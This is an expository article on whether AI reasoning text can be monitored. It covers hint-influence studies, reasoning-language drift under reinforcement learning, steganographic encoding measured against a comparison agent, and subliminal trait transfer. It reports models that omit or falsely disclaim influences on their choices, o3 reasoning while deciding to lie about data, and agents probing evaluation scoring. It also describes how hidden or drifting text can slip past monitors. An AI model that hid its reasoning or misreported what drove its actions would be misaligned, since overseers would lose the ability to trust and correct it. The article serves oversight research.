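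The main reply is that a monitor does not need a full explanation. It may be enough for the text to correlate with the behaviour that overseers care about, a point Young attributes to Baker and colleagues. The evaluations OpenAI published in December 2025 test for this weaker property. Some check whether a change to the prompt affected the model's behaviour, as a hint test does. Others check whether the reasoning contains the steps needed for a solution, or whether the output has a measurable property, such as exploiting a flaw in the reward.

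Reasoning models averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across this suite, on the score that multiplies the share of cases caught by the share correctly cleared. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that developers can raise the score, with some trade-offs. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing its new reasoning to the monitor also improved the monitor's predictions, even though that reasoning could contain rationalisations too.

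The score depends heavily on how an influence reaches the model. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks that contained an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices in a question about which flight to book. In one version the detail was a passing remark, while in another the prompt included an instruction to act on the detail and hide having done so. They counted how often a monitor recognised the influence when the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

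| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Detail mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing, with instructions to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates and so on | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard questions with a pattern in the example answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

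Models often wrote about the instruction even though it told them to hide its effect. They were much less likely to write about a passing remark, except when choosing a software library. In the everyday choices, telling the models to concentrate on practical matters such as price and timing hardly reduced the detail's influence but removed nearly all evidence of it from the text. The results in the last column are worrying because developers might add such instructions for good reasons.

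In some of the missed cases, the model discussed the detail and explicitly dismissed it rather than omitting it, although the detail had affected its behaviour. "I will set this aside" has its ordinary meaning in these cases and is a false report of what the model did.

The monitor was told which detail to look for, which made its task easier. But for the three Claude models it received only summaries of the reasoning, which may explain some of its misses. A better monitor might detect signs that this one missed, but no interpretation of the text would reveal an influence that left no trace in it.

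Duzan and Cooper Stickland then made the detail harder to use. They replaced a direct statement, such as that an airline's parent company had broken labour laws, with a chain of facts about owners and contractors scattered through the prompt. The model had to connect these facts before the detail could affect its choice. For the everyday choices they could adapt this way, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent. This supports the argument that models must write down long chains of dependent steps, though the monitor still missed about half the cases. Six links were enough for most of the models, but the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, needed 15.

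High average scores can hide this weakness. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied cases where agents had passed a check without doing the intended work. They found that about 77 per cent could be detected from the actions alone, so a monitor's overall accuracy revealed little about how well it handled the cases where detection depended on the reasoning.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. Exame describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent. A model that writes differently under test could be easier or harder to monitor in ordinary use.

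The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has become less optimistic about overseeing the strongest models. In May 2026, it judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well, but warned that they relied on properties future systems might lack. By December, its tests of unreleased models indicated that several of these properties were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

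Overseers may have to interpret reasoning text after an incident as well as during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Overseers can't always distinguish these motives using a record of actions, because both could lead an agent to look at the same files. What the agents did next is a better check on this interpretation, because agents that only wanted the answers would have had little reason to keep studying the scoring after finding them.

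## How reinforcement learning changes the language of reasoning

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR inferred the agents' motives from their reasoning. That inference depends on the words having kept their usual meanings, which reinforcement learning could change.

Researchers saw reward create and alter languages well before reasoning models existed, as two examples cited by Sullivan and Koller show. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel trained simple networks that began with no language, only a set of abstract symbols. Rewarding the networks for reaching their goals was enough to make them develop a code whose symbols combined somewhat as words do. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues took networks that already modelled language and had them play games in which one player must identify what another is describing. The networks' language drifted, and some words changed meaning.

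Those networks were rewarded for communicating, like the clerks in Lewis's game, but a reasoning model is rewarded for answering correctly, so its text only has to suit the model itself. Reasoning text has taken on unusual forms, put familiar words to new uses, and come to include passages that no outsider can follow. An unusual form may leave the meaning intact. Familiar words with new uses are more dangerous because a reader may not notice the change, whereas an overseer who can't read a passage at least knows that something is missing.

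### Mixed languages and clipped grammar

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early case. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

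For its next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target language was Chinese, a chain of thought with 90 Chinese words out of 100 would receive a reward of 0.9. This reward made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model, performance fell in coding but not in mathematics.

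*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models switched between Chinese and English while solving 500 mathematics problems written in Chinese.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
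| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the RLVR stage causes the language mixing. The effect depends heavily on the model and the language of the problem. None of these models switched languages on more than 0.6 per cent of the English problems. R1-Zero also mixed languages less than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling.

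Their clearest evidence comes from successive saved versions of a smaller model. Mixed-language responses did better than single-language responses to the same problems, so mixing became more frequent as reinforcement learning went on.

Mixing languages can help a model reason. When the researchers restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese, its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, possibly in part because the restriction blocked technical terms that the model knew best in English. But the same restriction improved its results on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that semantically accurate switching was associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. These are only correlations, and a model may switch more often because it is already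 struggling.

A bilingual reader can usually follow these switches. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word was clearer because the Chinese alternatives can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined". Each alternative also takes two tokens instead of one. Sullivan and Koller likewise doubt that language mixing is true drift, since bilingual people do it too.

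The habit has persisted in some later models. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent in GPT-5. Unusual forms also appear in what models write for users. Some users call the style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller quote the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which a programmer could probably work out means that only owners can merge.

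### Familiar words with new uses

OpenAI's o3 model often used ordinary words in unusual ways in its reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes this style, which people online call "Thinkish". In Thinkish, "watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting around constraints. A reader could guess these meanings from the words' ordinary ones. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadows", seem to change meaning with context, so a glossary would help less with them.

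OpenAI has published similar examples from a late stage of a reinforcement learning run. In one, the model considers using code although its instructions forbid it. It refers to itself as "Myself", describes code as "parted of conversation", and writes that overseers can inspect "vantage of conversation". An overseer who doesn't know exactly what "vantage" means can still tell from the surrounding sentences that the model expects overseers to see the code and decides to obey the instruction.

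New uses of words or symbols are harder to notice in text that otherwise looks normal. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model with RLVR and asked it how many jewels Siobhan had if she had two fewer than Aaron, who had 25. The model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The equation is false, but the answer is right. The model seems to have followed the word order of "2 fewer than Aaron" and used the minus sign to mean "fewer than".

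In another of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a man takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100. The model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" before correctly working out the discounted price of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the model's words refer to, but it could also be a mistake by a weak model. A Gemma model trained on worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, wrote "10 - 15 = 5" in one answer. To show that a phrase has a new meaning, a researcher would have to find that the model uses it the same way in many problems and responds to it in line with that meaning.

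### Passages that no reader can follow

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI released reasoning that o3 had written while deciding to lie about scientific data. It included the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", as *On Thinkish* reports. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above", followed by the clear "Now final code steps".

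*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes OpenAI's o3 as the extreme case of hard-to-read reasoning, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. If so, a developer's choices can affect legibility as much as the reward for correct answers does. But a model can learn to write tidier sentences without using the words the way its readers do.

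Frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and Jose (2025) tested whether these passages affected the models' answers. Sullivan and Koller report that removing the passages considerably reduced performance, and infer that the text was useful, and therefore legible, to the models.

A drop in accuracy after removing illegible passages doesn't prove that the model depended on their particular words. Removal takes away tokens, and even meaningless filler tokens can raise a model's accuracy. It might also leave a gap that disrupts the model's reasoning. A better test would replace each illegible passage with filler of the same length, or with an illegible passage from another question. If accuracy fell as much as it did after removal, the model probably depended on the original words.

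### Measuring drift

Sullivan and Koller's preprint of October 2026 is an attempt to explain why reasoning drifts. Let x be a question, z the reasoning and y the answer. P(z, y | x) is the probability that people would write that reasoning and answer in response to the question, and π(z, y | x) is the probability that the model would. The model's language drift is the expected KL divergence between the two:

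LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

where E_x is an average over the questions people ask. Drift is zero if the model writes everything with the same probability as people do, and it is large if the model almost never writes things that people often write. Nobody can calculate P, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

Let R(π) be the expected reward, which is the probability that the model's final answer matches the answer key. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems:

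1. RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. For any starting model and task, sup LD(πₙ) = ∞, where πₙ is the final checkpoint and sup is the least upper bound over all sequences of checkpoints in which R never falls.
2. Supervised fine-tuning does set an upper limit. For any starting model and source of examples, there is a finite number γ such that LD(πₙ) ≤ γ, provided that the model's fit to the examples never gets worse.
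3. Limiting drift limits reward. For every limit ε ≥ 0, there is a looser limit δ > ε such that the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε.

To prove the first theorem, Sullivan and Koller use a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, but still gives the best answer. They mix it with the starting model, giving the hypothetical model a weight of 1 − 1/(n+1) and the starting model a weight of 1/(n+1). The mixture's reward is never lower than the starting model's. As n increases, the probability of every ordinary piece of reasoning approaches zero, so drift grows without limit.

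Sullivan and Koller make clear that this proves only that the reward permits drift, not that the reward causes it. A real optimiser might never reach anything like the imagined model, which has to answer correctly after writing useless text. A real network may be unable to do that when a problem takes many steps that depend on earlier ones.

Real training can include other restraints. DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed change in the model but did not hold it to its original language.

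The second theorem is also weaker than it may sound. The limit γ is finite but could be very large, especially if the examples are unlike anything people write. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular model could drift further under supervised fine-tuning than under RLVR.

### Whether higher reward requires stranger reasoning

The third theorem has the most serious implication for oversight. Sullivan and Koller take it to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable without harming performance at the frontier. But their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning, and the two can be separated:

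LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(z | x) ‖ π(z | x) ) ] + E[ D_KL( P(y | x, z) ‖ π(y | x, z) ) ]

The first term compares the reasoning that people and the model write, and the second compares their answers given the same reasoning. Suppose people split evenly between two answers to a question, 65 and 56, and 65 is correct. The model writes each piece of reasoning with the same probability as people do, but training makes it more likely to answer 65.

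| Model's probability of answering 65 | Drift on this question |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 |

Drift increases without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though the wording of its reasoning stays the same. The theorem holds only because a model that never gives a wrong answer is infinitely far from people who sometimes do. Mathematically, a model can keep the human distribution of reasoning exactly and still earn the highest possible reward.

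Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection and argue that most human reasoning leads to wrong answers on a task that people find very hard. If a model wrote the same faulty reasoning but then answered correctly, its interpretation of that reasoning must have moved far from the original meaning.

This could happen if a model wrote "the total is 56" and treated it as a cue to answer 65, just as the disguised Catalan program subtracts 10 from each number it reads. But the model could also ignore the faulty reasoning and work out the answer in its activations. The words would then have lost their influence on the answer without gaining a new meaning. Or the model might notice the mistake at the last moment, which would require it to understand the words in their ordinary sense.

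In some cases, drift would bring the model closer to the ordinary meaning. Suppose everyone writes "40 + 25 = 65", but half of them accidentally reverse the digits when they copy the result into the answer box. A model that always copies the number correctly will show the drift in the table, even though its answers match the written result more often than people's do. An overseer could distinguish this from drift away from the ordinary meaning by changing the number consistently throughout the reasoning and seeing how the answer changes.

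Even the reasoning itself can drift without its language becoming strange. If people conclude with "the total is 65" half the time and "that makes 65" the other half, a model that writes "the total is 65" 99.9 per cent of the time also has a divergence of 2.76, although its English is perfect and only less varied. A new, correct proof in plain English could also count as drift, just because people would rarely have written it.

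So the theorem doesn't establish that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The evidence that it does comes from experiments, such as the slight drop in performance with DeepSeek's language reward. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally, and they don't claim to know how much drift a useful gain in reward would require.

### An experiment with small models

Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift in the language of reasoning is a side effect of learning new behaviour. If a model can already solve a task, training only has to make it more reliable, which they call behaviour sharpening. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model, so in this case the language should hardly change. If the model can't yet solve the task, it has to learn new behaviour, and the way it writes may change as well.

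To test this, Sullivan and Koller used three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, separately with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured legibility to other models. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90 per cent of the way through, and asked three small instruction-trained models to guess the answer it was leading to. These models weren't given the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer from the model that wrote the reasoning, whether or not that answer was right.

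They then repeated the test with readers from the other four runs of the same model and training method, to see whether separate runs had developed the same habits. Because RLVR and supervised fine-tuning often produced different accuracy, they compared the two at their best checkpoints and again at checkpoints with similar accuracy. In the lower four rows of the table, a negative number means the reasoning was harder to read after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. Each number is an area under the curve covering all ten cuts.

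| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Readers from other runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Readers from other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

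RLVR made reasoning less legible than fine-tuning did in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Before training, Qwen could already answer most of the problems, but it often went on to invent another question after its answer, which lowered its reward. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Qwen therefore fits their explanation, but three models are too few to rule out that other differences between them caused the result.

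The results for Llama and Gemma are consistent with drift, but they could have another explanation. The fine-tuned models had imitated human solutions to the same kind of problem, and those solutions tend to be short and direct. After RLVR, Llama often restated the facts of the question one by one. A reader might find the answer harder to predict from such text even if every word had its ordinary meaning.

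Sullivan and Koller also conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, because runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading one another's reasoning after RLVR than after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned runs would be expected to share a style, since they had all learned from the same solutions. The RLVR runs had no common model to imitate, so they could have become less alike without any of them developing a private vocabulary.

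Sullivan and Koller also replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another question. This made the model's original answer much less likely, by 0.69 on average in one RLVR run of Llama. So the models were using what they wrote, even where other readers found it harder to follow. The experiment didn't produce anything as obscure as the passages from o3 and GPT-5, and Sullivan and Koller attribute this to its small models and easy problems.

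### Shorthand, by-product or noise

An overseer should respond differently to illegible text depending on why the model writes it. The text may be a useful shorthand whose content the overseer is missing, or it may be noise, in which case there may be nothing to decode. It could also have started as a purposeless by-product of training, whether or not it later became useful to the model.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* favours shorthand as the explanation for changes in reasoning text. It argues that human languages change slowly because listeners still have to understand speakers, while a model can use whichever token works best for it because no human has to understand its reasoning text. The argument leaves out the model's own later passes, which still have to use the text, though the text doesn't have to make sense to anyone else.

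The shorthand explanation is more convincing for language mixing, where the English word "undefined" saved a token and avoided an ambiguity, than for "disclaim disclaim". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asks why efficient shorthand would repeat a word several times, and suggests instead that o3's writing slowly changed because nothing encouraged it to stay humanlike.

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* offers a speculative account of how this might happen. As training goes on, the model succeeds more often, so strange words in its reasoning receive more and more reward. This doesn't work for GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same question:

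score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Each success scores +1 if 8 of 16 attempts succeed, but only about +0.26 if 15 do. A strange word in a successful attempt therefore gets less reinforcement as the model improves. A word that is equally common in successes and failures gets no reinforcement on average. Other training algorithms may behave differently.

Luck could still spread a strange word under GRPO. Suppose the word appears in only one attempt, which succeeds when half the others fail. The optimiser then makes every token in that attempt more probable, including the strange word, because the reward doesn't show which tokens helped. The word will appear more often in later attempts, and may again be reinforced by chance. Early luck settled the clerks' code in much the same way. Once the word is common, the model can also learn to respond to it in later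 passes, so a word that began as a by-product can become a signal.

Much of o3's odd vocabulary therefore most plausibly began as a by-product, though nobody has traced a word through training to confirm this. Jose's result is some evidence that illegible passages are not all noise by the end of training, but it can't show whether they help because of what the words have come to mean or only because they add computation.

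### Whether another model could translate

Some safety plans assume that a second model could translate hard-to-read reasoning. Models can sometimes read text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study in which Zhu, Peng and colleagues prompted models to compress text until people couldn't read it. The compression had little effect on how well models could use the text. But a code that arose during one model's training might be harder for another model to read than text compressed through prompting.

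In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide the nearest evidence about ordinary reasoning. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, gave increasingly long portions to two much weaker models, and measured how often they then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so strong models can still write reasoning that weaker ones can use.

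A low score on this test may mean only that the stronger model skipped steps. A weaker monitor could be unable to follow such reasoning even if every word were translated correctly.

An earlier checkpoint of the same model might be a better translator because it shares most of the model's history, but if a word's meaning had changed since then, the checkpoint would probably still use the old one. Developers could instead use a series of checkpoints, each translating the reasoning of the next. *On Thinkish* describes how the Old English word "gesælig", meaning roughly "blessed", became "silly" over a thousand years, although every generation could understand its parents. A series of checkpoints might similarly follow a gradual change in meaning, but each translation could add mistakes, and the method would fail if the meaning changed suddenly between two checkpoints.

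Whether this would work is an open question. A researcher could test a translation by replacing the original passage with it and checking whether the model reached the same answer. The translator shouldn't see the question, because it might solve the problem itself and write its own solution instead of a translation.

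## Whether text can carry information its readers do not see

A translator helps only if the overseer knows that a passage needs translating. Garbled text makes this obvious. But a model could also write fluent, sensible English that carries extra information for a reader who knows where to look, and the overseer would then have no reason to ask for a translation.

In Lewis's signalling game, the auditor at least knows that the coloured cards are signals. Suppose the first clerk instead attaches a polite note to each expense claim, and the second clerk can tell from some detail of the wording which claimants are friends. The auditor can read every note correctly as English and still miss this. Each note then has two determinate contents, an ordinary one that all three people share and another that only the clerks share.

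### The forms that encoded reasoning could take

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* divides encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning, and claims that these cover all the possibilities. In linguistic drift, a model develops its own way of expressing things until its text resembles an unknown language. In steganography, the model hides a second meaning in text that reads normally. Alien reasoning relies on concepts that people don't have, so a reader may know every word without understanding the argument, like a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics.

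Readers usually notice drift and alien reasoning because the text is hard to follow, but there are exceptions. The model that wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and gave the right answer seems to have changed the use of one symbol in otherwise ordinary text. A layperson may also wrongly believe that they have understood a proof. Readers can't notice steganography in a single text, though a large collection of texts might show unusual patterns.

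According to the roadmap, a model that encoded its reasoning on purpose would probably begin with drift, because steganography also has to keep the visible text plausible. Training could reverse this order. If developers penalise reasoning that looks strange, they discourage drift but may encourage hidden meanings. Penalising departures from the original model's wording could have the same effect, because it limits which words the model chooses more than how it uses them.

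When the roadmap appeared in October 2025, nobody had shown a model encoding its reasoning to a significant degree without being told or trained to. But researchers had found that training pressure on reasoning text can remove the content that reveals a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

### Comparing two readers

The classical theory of steganography starts from a problem Simmons posed in 1984, in which two prisoners plan an escape through messages a warden can read. The warden compares their messages with a known distribution of innocent ones. A hidden message is secure if the messages containing it are statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones.

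Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* why this test doesn't suit reasoning text. To collect innocent examples, a researcher would already have to know which texts hide something. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models that examples from one may not show what is normal for another. Some known schemes for hiding information produce text with exactly the same distribution as innocent text, so comparing distributions could not detect them.

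Anwar and colleagues instead look at how a message affects its readers' decisions. Useful hidden information should help the intended receiver make better decisions, so they compare the receiver with a "Sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. When a model reasons alone, it is both the sender and the receiver.

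Let U be the best average score an agent can achieve. The gain from the message is

I = U(with the message) − U(without it)

and the steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing by the receiver's gain, when that is positive, gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose the task is to say whether an expense claim contains a falsified figure. The model that wrote the reasoning is right 50 per cent of the time without it and 90 per cent with it, while the Sentinel improves from 55 to 65 per cent. The model gains 40 percentage points and the Sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the model's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the benefit the model gets from the text is unavailable to the Sentinel. If the Sentinel had improved to 95 per cent, the gap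 would be zero, even if the text looked odd.

Unlike the classical test, which examines the form of the text, the gap depends on how the text is used. One hidden fact can produce a large gap if it changes a decision, while a long hidden message that helps with nothing produces none. Measuring the gap doesn't require a collection of innocent texts, but someone has to choose a task with known answers. Anwar and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a cipher that garbled words and left numerals readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the original questions, so an overseer who had tried only that task would have concluded that the text contained no hidden information. But the gap was large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

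### What the comparison agent has to be like

The measure assumes that the Sentinel differs from the receiver only in lacking the code. A less able Sentinel might fail to use a difficult proof that hides nothing, which would produce a gap without a code. A weak Sentinel can also make the gap negative. In one experiment, a small Sentinel gained more than the receiver from lightly ciphered text because it had done so much worse without text. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence of a code.

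Even a persistent gap doesn't show that anyone meant to hide something. An able reader could miss the information because of drift or alien concepts as well as a secret message, so the measure doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar convention from a hidden one. To tell them apart, an overseer also has to consider whether the text has a fluent and innocent reading.

The definition uses each agent's best possible performance, which researchers can only estimate. They will overestimate the gap if they fail to get the Sentinel's best performance, and they may miss a real gap if they fail to get the receiver's. They will also miss information that affects the receiver's behavior only after the test.

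Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on three models that they trained with reinforcement learning to keep track of a coin. Two models used code words, one with a small codebook and the other with a larger one, and the third reasoned in plain language.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger codebook | Plain language | 0.92 |
| Larger codebook | Smaller codebook | 0.29 |
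| Smaller codebook | Plain language | 0.70 |

In the second row, the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 37, so the gap is 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The Sentinels in the second and third rows each lacked two code words, but their gaps were very different, so counting the unfamiliar words in a text is a poor way to estimate how much a reader is missing. When the same model was both receiver and Sentinel, the gap was about zero.

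A Sentinel's ability depends partly on how long it reasons. When the researchers made Sentinels reason for longer about the coded text, the Sentinels worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. The researchers also trained a small model to reduce the gap by paraphrasing the text without changing the receiver's answers. Its paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap, mostly by giving the Sentinel more information it could use. This is encouraging for plans that depend on translation, though the code was simple and the researchers had planted it themselves. They did not look for a code in the reasoning of a model that nobody had trained or equipped to use one.

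Text can also carry information that is easy to overlook but not hidden by this definition. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its summary. The past decisions it learned from had depended on nationality, but training penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model still matched about 90 per cent of the decisions, while a rule based on income and expenses would have matched only 70 per cent. But the original model, which had not had this training, predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well, so there was no positive gap. Someone who read a few summaries might still have noticed nothing wrong.

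For human overseers, the natural Sentinel is therefore a person or a model that approximates human understanding, as Anwar and colleagues suggest. The result may also change as training continues. In a similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first conveyed information in a way that other models could use, but after much more reinforcement learning switched to a way that they couldn't.

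Anthropic has looked for encoded reasoning with Fabien Roger's version of the paraphrase test, fine-tuning a base model on both the original text and paraphrases of it. Anwar and colleagues object that the base model might never learn the original model's code. Paraphrasing would then make no difference, and the test would miss the code. The paraphraser might also drop ordinary reasoning steps, which would make text with no code look encoded.

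### Subliminal learning

In all these tests, an agent reads the text while it works on a task. Text can also affect a model that trains on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that has no apparent connection with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual procedure:

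1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat". *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues mainly used numbers to transfer traits in these experiments, but also used computer code and reasoning text.

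Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They gave a mathematical explanation for this, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small amount Δw. Its outputs on the number prompts then change by about JΔw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If a student with the original weights takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔw. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

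Δw · (JᵀJΔw) = |JΔw|²

which can't be negative. By imitating the teacher's numbers, the student moves towards the teacher's weights, and this may bring some of the liking for cats with it. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested small Pythia models, some of which share their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model with no special preference.

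| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect in the last row is small but unlikely to be due to chance: 5,010 students exceeded every control, and chance alone would produce more than 586 such students only about one time in twenty. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language, so transfer might be weaker with ordinary training.

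Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Tang and colleagues got transfer by fine-tuning a whole model, so LoRA can't be the only cause, although their model was much smaller.

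Nief and colleagues also showed that whether the trait appears can depend on the surrounding text. One student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of replies when the prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. A developer who tested the student without those instructions could easily miss the trait.

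A statistical test may detect a signal in the numbers that a reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies. In Pythia models this preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer, which means that much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. The classical test could work here, because a researcher can get innocent sequences from the original model and compare the frequencies. The comparison would show that something had changed, but not that the change involved dogs or elephants. In OLMo, another model family, random numbers preserved only 5 to 36 per cent of the transfer. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the transfer, which suggests that their order mattered more in those models.

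The numbers probably don't mean "cats" in the way a clerk's red card means a wrong total. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always favour the thing in question, so the results can't show whether a student acquires the preference or only the concept. It also summarises an explanation from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), in which the teacher's instruction has roughly the effect of adding a particular vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. If so, the numbers could transfer a trait without being a message that any model can read.

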